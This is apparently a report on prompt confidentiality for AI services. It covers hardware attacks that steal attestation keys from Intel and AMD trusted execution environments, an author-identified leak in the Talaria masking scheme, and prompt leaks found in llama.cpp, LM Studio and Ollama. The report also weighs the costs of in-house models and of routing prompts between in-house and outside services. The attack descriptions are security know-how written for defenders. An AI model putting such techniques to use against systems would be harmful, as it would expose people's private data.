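| Battering RAM | Brief access to the motherboard and a device costing under €50 | Memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
| WireTap | Access to the server and under $1,000 of second-hand parts | The key that signs Intel SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail | Access to the server, control of its operating system and under $1,000 of parts | The keys that sign Intel SGX and TDX attestation, and secrets inside AMD's newest protected machines |

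The first two attacks worked on an older type of memory, DDR4. TEE.fail, published on October 28, extended them to DDR5, which current servers use.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in how server chips encrypt memory. When the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is identical. An attacker who records the traffic can gradually build a dictionary that matches encrypted blocks to their contents. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, far less than servers need.

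Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one server's memory, because the key lets its holder sign false statements for other machines. A dishonest host could open up one server, take the key, and run customers' prompts on ordinary machines while the customers' software saw valid signatures. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with an unprotected chatbot interface. It passed NVIDIA's attestation because they presented an NVIDIA statement from a different computer as their own.

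The chip makers haven't fixed the problem. AMD plans no mitigation because its design never covered physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope, and Intel told the researchers that a processor update couldn't change how existing chips encrypt memory. Schneier objects that physical access is the threat these products are supposed to defend against.

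Each position makes sense for a different kind of customer. The makers warned in their technical papers that the hardware needs physical protection. A customer who mainly fears a remote intruder or a nosy support engineer loses little from these attacks, but one who distrusts the provider can't rely on it to guard the building. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible ways in, and warns that the attack leaves no trace. An intelligence agency that wants one company's prompts could presumably buy the €50 equipment and find a technician to help.

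Another attack, from May 2026, requires no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone could extract a root secret from one generation of AMD chips, the EPYC Milan processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from that secret, so someone who has it could presumably make a vulnerable chip appear fully updated. If a provider still uses Milan servers, their attestation is weak evidence for its customers.

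Chuang and colleagues suggest two defences that don't require new chips. Customers can demand proof that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept statements only from particular processors known to be in one. Apple does something similar in its expansion to Google Cloud, announced in June 2026. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system. For any part that could leak user data, chips from at least two unrelated manufacturers must attest to the software, so a stolen Intel key alone wouldn't be enough to fake this check. Apple planned to phase in the protections over that summer, so early users didn't have all of them.

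### What sealing costs

Early measurements suggested that a provider would need about a fifth more hardware to serve the same customers in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared two models with and without that mode. The first token of an answer took 22% longer to arrive with the smaller model and 28% longer with the larger one. The paper reports that throughput dropped by 17.7% and 21.1%, but it divides the difference by the slower speed. Measured from normal speed, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. The published figures are the extra capacity the provider would need.

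Newer chips lose less performance when they are set up carefully. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1.5% when a large model ran on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With standard software, the loss could reach 30 to 40%. Much of it came from instructions the main processor sends to the GPU. Each one crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a model may need nearly 200 per token. In a simplified test, the confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. Recording the whole sequence of instructions once and replaying it as a single instruction cut the slowdown to 4%.

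Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so they have a reason to present the cost as low. But they ran both modes on the same machine and published the bad results with the good ones. Neither team tested whether the protection holds, and Wang and colleagues ran with Secure Boot, one of the usual security features, switched off. Even if the protection requires a fifth more hardware, the cost seems modest for a bank or a defence contractor.

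### Sealing only part of the work

A provider may not want to put its whole model in sealed machines. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, a system that runs the heavy multiplication on ordinary GPUs. A sealed virtual machine controlled by the customer does the rest of the computation and disguises the numbers before sending them to the GPUs. The design is also meant to hide the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from the customer.

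As a simplified example, suppose the sealed machine has turned part of the prompt into the numbers 5 and 8, and the provider's secret weights are 3 and 1. The correct result is 5 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 23.

1. During setup, the sealed machine sends the provider two mask numbers, 1 and 2. The provider applies its weights and returns 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.
2. For each new token, the sealed machine picks a fresh secret number, say 10, and multiplies the mask by it to get 10 and 20.
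3. It adds these to the prompt's numbers and sends 15 and 28.
4. The provider returns 15 × 3 + 28 × 1 = 73.
5. The sealed machine subtracts 10 × 5 = 50 and gets 23.

The provider never sees the 5 and the 8. The customer learns only that the first weight plus twice the second makes 5, which is true of many pairs of weights. In the general form, *E* is the table of numbers from the prompt, *W* the weights, *P* the public mask and *S* the fresh secret:

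*EW* = (*E* + *SP*)*W* − *S*(*PW*).

The provider computes the first term, and the sealed machine already has *PW* from the setup.

With Talaria, the model gave the same answers as it did without protection. An attack on the model's intermediate numbers recovered about 97.6% of the prompt tokens without protection, and 1.34% with Talaria.

However, the mask as the paper describes it has a weakness, because the provider knows that the second mask number is always twice the first. If the provider doubles the 15 and subtracts 28, the mask cancels out and leaves 2, which is also 2 × 5 − 8. The provider learns something exact about the prompt without knowing the secret 10. In a real model, each token has *d* numbers and the public mask has *m* rows, with *m* smaller than *d*, so the provider can cancel the mask in at least *d* − *m* independent ways.

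The paper's appendix warns against masks of this kind, but the method of recovering the result depends on them. A larger *m* would leak less of the prompt but reveal more about the weights. The tests used three attacks that other researchers had designed for data without such masks, so the 1.34% figure doesn't measure how well an attack that cancels the mask would work. Talaria also assumes that the provider follows the protocol and that nobody physically attacks the sealed machine.

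### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption, an older alternative to a sealed chip, lets a server calculate with data it can't read. As a crude illustration, a customer who wants to add 3 and 5 could multiply both by a secret 7 and send 21 and 35. The server adds them and returns 56, which the customer divides by 7 to get 8. Real schemes hide the data much more securely, and the most general ones allow any calculation.

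Secure multiparty computation splits the data between companies. A price of 40 could go to one company as 13 and to another as 27. If each triples its share, the results are 39 and 81, which add up to 120, triple the original price. Neither company learns the price unless they combine their shares.

With these methods, the customer relies on mathematics, or on several companies not colluding, and an interposer on the memory would capture nothing readable. But the methods are far too slow for large models. Anderson and colleagues note that the methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times as much computation. They judged homomorphic encryption to be many orders of magnitude too inefficient, and expected practical AI services to process readable data for the foreseeable future.

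### What the provider still sees

A sealed machine hides the text of a prompt, but a provider that bills by use still needs to know which account sent it, which model answered and how many tokens were processed. So the retailer whose chatbot traffic follows its sales would still reveal its growth. Anderson and colleagues also found that Google's system didn't pad its messages, so an observer could infer the length of each request and answer. The timing of requests could reveal when an email or call had arrived, because the phone might send a summary request immediately. Traffic analysis therefore still works on sealed systems unless the provider adds defences.

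Google also hides which account a request comes from. One server checks that the phone is genuine and signs a token without seeing its final form, so Google can't later match the token to the phone. The phone then sends its request through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, much as in Oblivious HTTP. The auditors found that someone might still link a user to a request by comparing times, but rated this hard to exploit. A company that pays through a business account doesn't get this anonymity.

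Sealed hardware also leaves a gap when an organization uses agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* points out that the evidence for confidential GPUs mostly concerns the model's processing and doesn't cover the tools an agent uses. A research agent's web searches, for example, still leave the sealed machine.

A provider can still check for misuse when prompts are sealed. In Google's system, a separate sealed server checks each answer for policy violations and copyrighted material before the phone receives it. Google can also limit how many tokens each device gets, which restricts heavy abuse without revealing who sent which request. A business service could run a classifier inside the protected area and let out only an alert, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is meant to do.

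If the alert contains only one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, there are 32 possible alerts. That is five bits of information, far too little to carry a contract. But alerts, like stored classifier scores, can reveal an internal investigation.

The customer needs to know what the classifier detects. Attestation can prove that the provider is running the same classifier as last month, but if the provider keeps the weights secret, the customer can't tell whether the classifier was also trained to detect takeover plans.

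## Does running the model in-house remove the exposure?

An organization that runs a model itself no longer has to trust an AI provider, whether or not that provider uses sealed hardware. But the organization's own staff and anyone who breaks in can still read the prompts, and with some kinds of in-house model, a supplier still has access too.

### Four kinds of in-house

| Arrangement | Who can still read prompts |
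|---|---|
| An open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on the organization's own servers | Its administrators, and any contractor who runs the servers |
| A vendor's model installed on the customer's premises | The same people, plus the vendor's engineers if they can log in or receive logs |
| A government cloud with no internet connection | The officials who administer it, and the cloud company's security-cleared staff if they operate it |
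| A model on an employee's computer | The employee, the IT staff who manage the computer, and other programs on the same account |

An organization can use an open-weight model without running it in-house. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that these models' share of traffic through Vercel's popular router rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The prompts in that traffic still go to outside hosts. A company that rents processors and installs the model itself is less exposed, but whoever operates the rented machines could still access their memory.

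The second arrangement also varies. Cohere's *Sovereign AI in Germany* advertises installation either on the customer's premises or in a private section of a cloud, where somebody else owns the machines. In both cases, the customer should find out what the vendor's engineers can see when they fix a fault.

Microsoft built a well-known example of the third. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had deployed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud cut off from the internet. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive responsible, said the model could read files but not learn from them, because otherwise it might also learn from users' questions and somehow reveal them. Claude Gov also prevents the company that made the model from seeing prompts.

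The US Air Force launched an experimental chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024 for unclassified work, as a stopgap while commercial products went through security checks. In April 2025, the Army blocked it on its networks, citing data security. To the Army, the Air Force was an outside provider. A subsidiary of a large company could be in the same position if it has to send its prompts to headquarters.

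Running the model on an employee's own computer lets the fewest people read the prompts, but it leaves the organization with no central record to consult if something goes wrong.

### The Illusion of Local Privacy

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested how well prompts stay confidential on a machine the user controls. They studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs models, and two popular desktop applications, Ollama and LM Studio. They looked for failures at four boundaries: the loading of the model file, the computer's memory, the files applications leave on disk, and the separation between users who share a server.

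Much as Dragos did with its canary tokens, they put a new random identifier in each prompt, then searched for it in places where it shouldn't have been. The four models they used had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop.

**Loading the model.** An attacker could publish a corrupted model file that takes over the server when loaded. The team tried about 100 malformed files, then ran the loader more than 12 million times on automatically altered ones. The loader rejected all the malformed files and never crashed. The team doesn't conclude that the loader is secure, and cites flaws that others have found in the same software. The tests also can't detect a model trained to misbehave if its file is valid.

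In one team's tests, 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt remained in the server's memory after the model had answered. The software makes these copies as it unpacks the request and prepares it for the model, and doesn't overwrite them afterward. After twelve users had taken turns on one server, the team could recover 110 copies, which included prompts from 11 of the users. Twelve users at 13 copies each would have left 156, so later requests had probably overwritten about 30%.

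The assumed attacker is another program on the same user account, such as a plugin. Moving part of the work to a graphics processor didn't solve the problem, because the main processor still handles the text. The team found no copies of the text after the server program shut down, but they can't say whether traces remained in physical memory.

They also wrote a patch that wipes some of the places where prompts collect. It cut the recoverable text from 10.8 to 3.4 megabytes, and wiping the model's working cache changed response times by less than 0.6%. But prompts from 11 of the 12 users were still recoverable, because a prompt can be recovered from a single surviving copy.

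In the version tested, LM Studio wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where the team found them days later. After the team turned off the setting for logging sensitive data and restarted the program, new prompts no longer appeared in the log. The team found no prompts in Ollama's files.

The worst failure was on a shared llama.cpp server that an administrator had set up to save conversations. The server checked that each user had a valid key but not that a saved conversation belonged to that user, so one user could load another's. This worked in all 200 trials. When the user who had loaded the conversation asked the model to continue, the model repeated the owner's secret in 126 trials. Two models did so every time, and another did so once in 50 trials.

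Because the server used a shared cache, users could also tell from response times whether someone had recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning. The difference was clear even over an ordinary internet connection. Some commercial services once had the same leak.

Ibrahim and colleagues reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. They suggest checking who owns each saved conversation, separating users' caches, turning off sensitive logging, and wiping every copy of a prompt after use. Until the software does all this, an administrator can run a separate server program for each team and restart it after sensitive work.

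These results come from small models and desktop software on one machine, plus a rerun by a collaborator on another. A large company would more likely use server software such as vLLM or SGLang, which may or may not have the same flaws. Many small servers are also open to outsiders. On July 4, 2026, the team counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone on the internet could reach, though they didn't try to read any prompts.

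### What still leaves the building

A model answering a question from its own parameters doesn't need an internet connection. Monitoring of 205 Ollama sessions on an isolated network detected no attempts to contact the outside world. An organization can repeat this test with its own software by blocking outgoing traffic and recording any attempted connections.

An in-house model can still expose information when it runs as an agent, because agents send requests to outside services. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), a study by the Belgian research centre imec, notes that coding agents browse the web as well as write text. A network observer can see which sites an agent visits, and a search engine receives the full query. If the planning team's agent searches for "iron foundries near Monterrey with spare capacity", the search company learns nearly as much as an AI provider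 would have from the original prompt. Any other outside tool, such as a translation service or a customer database hosted elsewhere, receives whatever the agent sends it.

Software updates are another connection. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a serious flaw in Ollama's Windows updater that could let an attacker run code on the user's machine and reportedly went unpatched for more than 90 days. An organization can turn off automatic updates and carry files in by hand, but it will then probably be slower to install security fixes. The intruder at NEAR AI got in through a flaw in SGLang, which any company can run on its own servers.

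Usage statistics are usually less revealing. By default, vLLM has sent its developers details such as the processor type and model, but not prompts, and an administrator can turn this off. Support data deserves more care. When a server crashes, a vendor may ask for its logs or a copy of its memory to find the cause. If the software leaves copies of prompts in memory, the memory file could contain the whole legal department's questions from the last hour.

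### The log moves inside

An organization that uses several providers spreads its prompts among them. If it moves all the work to one in-house server and logs everything, that single store is worth more to a thief than any one provider's logs of its prompts. CodeWall's agent broke into McKinsey's Lilli, and that was an internal system too. An organization's own administrators can also read an in-house store, and they may be the most dangerous readers from a counterintelligence standpoint.

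Separating the log by project limits what one person can see. If the manufacturer keeps 18 million prompts, divided equally among 60 projects, someone with access to one project can read only 300,000 of them. The separation has to include saved conversations and caches, since those leaked between users in the tests on llama.cpp. Separation also makes misuse across several projects harder to notice, so someone outside IT may need a way to search all the projects, with a second person's approval.

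Each project should have its own encryption key, and the people who run the storage shouldn't hold the keys, so that an administrator who copies the database can't read the prompts. Companies often keep backups much longer than the original data, so a prompt deleted after 30 days may survive on a backup for a year. Destroying a project's key makes that project's prompts unreadable in every backup, but the company must first check that no court order or record-keeping law requires it to keep them.

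The company should keep the record of searches and exports on a separate system that the log's administrators can't edit, and someone who doesn't report to the head of IT should review that record. The company can also plant a few canary tokens in its own log.

Encrypting the log doesn't stop an administrator of the model server from reading prompts as they arrive. For most work, requiring two people to approve any change to that server may be enough. An internal investigation needs stronger protection, and the simplest option is a separate computer that the investigators run themselves. A small model should be able to handle six weeks of door-badge records.

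### How much capability it costs

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best commercial ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a commercial model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a broad index. The gap was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. An agency that can't use Chinese models would therefore be about three months further behind.

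Confidentiality is a weaker reason to ban Chinese models run in-house than it was to ban DeepSeek's app, because a downloaded model is a file of numbers and sends nothing by itself. Some risk remains if the model controls an agent with internet access, because nobody can fully check what its makers trained it to do.

Other measures give a similar or larger gap:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.
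- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete. It concludes that either kind of model can do tasks of under eight hours.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer delay in hacking and defence, which matters because security teams have some of the best reasons to keep their prompts inside.
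- *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones.

The last result suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because their developers train on similar questions. A company should therefore try a model on its own work before buying hardware to run it.

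For many office tasks, it hardly matters if a model is a few months behind the best. Models from well over a year ago could answer the purchasing analyst's question about leaving a supply contract. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best commercial models by a year or less.

### How much money it costs

The largest open-weight models need expensive machines. The hardware prices below come from two Chinese articles published in July 2026, 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* and 快刀青衣's *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, and are converted at seven yuan to the dollar.

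| Model | Processors | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 H200 | $270,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 H200 | $540,000 |
| Kimi K3, as its maker recommends | 64 | $2.4 to 3.7 million |

Kimi K3 can run on fewer than sixty-four processors. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives eight of NVIDIA's newer GB300 processors as the minimum and recommends several machines for heavy use. aistack ran the model on eight similar processors.

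That study tested models on different hardware with 64 real coding tasks. A small model on a single processor solved about a third of them. GLM-5.2 on eight processors solved 62.5%, the same share as Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model. Kimi K3 solved 86.4%, but the tasks may have been in its training data. Its score also isn't a whole number of tasks out of 64, so some runs probably weren't counted.

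The in-house models were much slower. GLM-5.2 took a median of 26 minutes per task and Kimi K3 took 38, which was about eight times as long as the commercial service. One machine could handle 24 sessions at once with GLM-5.2 and 16 with Kimi K3.

The model's speed greatly affects the cost per person. Cline, which makes a coding agent, puts the rent for an eight-processor machine at $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. If each developer keeps an agent busy 20% of the time, the machine's 24 sessions can serve 120 developers, at about $3,500 each. But if the model takes five times as long to do the same work, each developer occupies a session all day, and the machine serves only 24, at $17,500 each. For comparison, aistack cites data in which an employee who outspends 90% of colleagues costs nearly $7,300 a year in commercial AI fees.

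Cosine, which sells coding agents for disconnected networks, estimates that hardware for 500 developers costs £835,000 to £1.17 million a year, or roughly £1,700 to £2,300 each, assuming 13 to 20% of them are active at a time. This is close to the cheaper end. Neither figure includes all the staff needed to keep the system running and secure.

An organization that owns its machines also pays for them when they are idle. Average use of processors for internal developer tools is 15 to 22%, according to published data cited by aistack. The study concludes that saving money is probably not a good reason to buy the machines, but that having data that can't leave the building may be.

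### Sending only some work outside

Many organizations will want to keep sensitive prompts on an in-house model and send the rest to a commercial one. A gateway can route each prompt by checking it for project names or using a small model to classify it.

Companies already sort prompts by difficulty to save money. The firms in Gillin's article use cheap models for easy work and expensive ones for hard work, and aistack mentions sending only the hardest 20% to a leading commercial model. Sorting by difficulty can conflict with confidentiality. Working out how to finance a takeover is both difficult and secret, so the gateway would send it to an outside model. The organization has to sort by confidentiality first and accept weaker answers to some of its most important questions.

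The gateway will also make mistakes. Suppose a company sends 100,000 prompts a day, 2,000 of them sensitive. If the gateway keeps 90% of the sensitive ones in-house, 200 still go out every day.

Sorting the prompts also makes the sensitive ones easier to find. Of the 6,700 prompts that stay inside, 1,800 are sensitive, so a snooping administrator who opens one at random has a 27% chance of finding a sensitive one, compared with 2% in the unsorted log. Keeping half the ordinary prompts inside as well lowers the chance to about 3.5%, but the in-house model then has to handle more than seven times as many requests.

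An outside provider can learn something from the prompts it stops receiving. If the legal department normally sends 400 prompts a day and the number suddenly drops to 250, the provider might guess that the department has started work on something confidential, because random variation would usually be only about 20 prompts. A provider that knows what the department usually asks about could also tell from the remaining prompts which subjects have disappeared.

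Choosing between the in-house and outside models by a fixed rule for each team reveals less than choosing for each prompt. If the investigators and the takeover team always use the in-house model, even for hotel bookings, their traffic to the outside provider doesn't change when a secret project begins. This is somewhat less convenient, and it doesn't solve the problem of ordinary employees who come across something sensitive. For example, a coding agent may start on a harmless bug and open a confidential file on its twentieth step. By then the provider has the first nineteen steps, and if the gateway moves the task in-house at that point, the provider can see where the requests stopped.

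The company also needs to decide what happens when the in-house model is at capacity. Demand for these systems peaks in mid-afternoon, and a gateway set up for convenience might send the overflow to a commercial provider. For sensitive work, the gateway should hold requests until the in-house model can process them.
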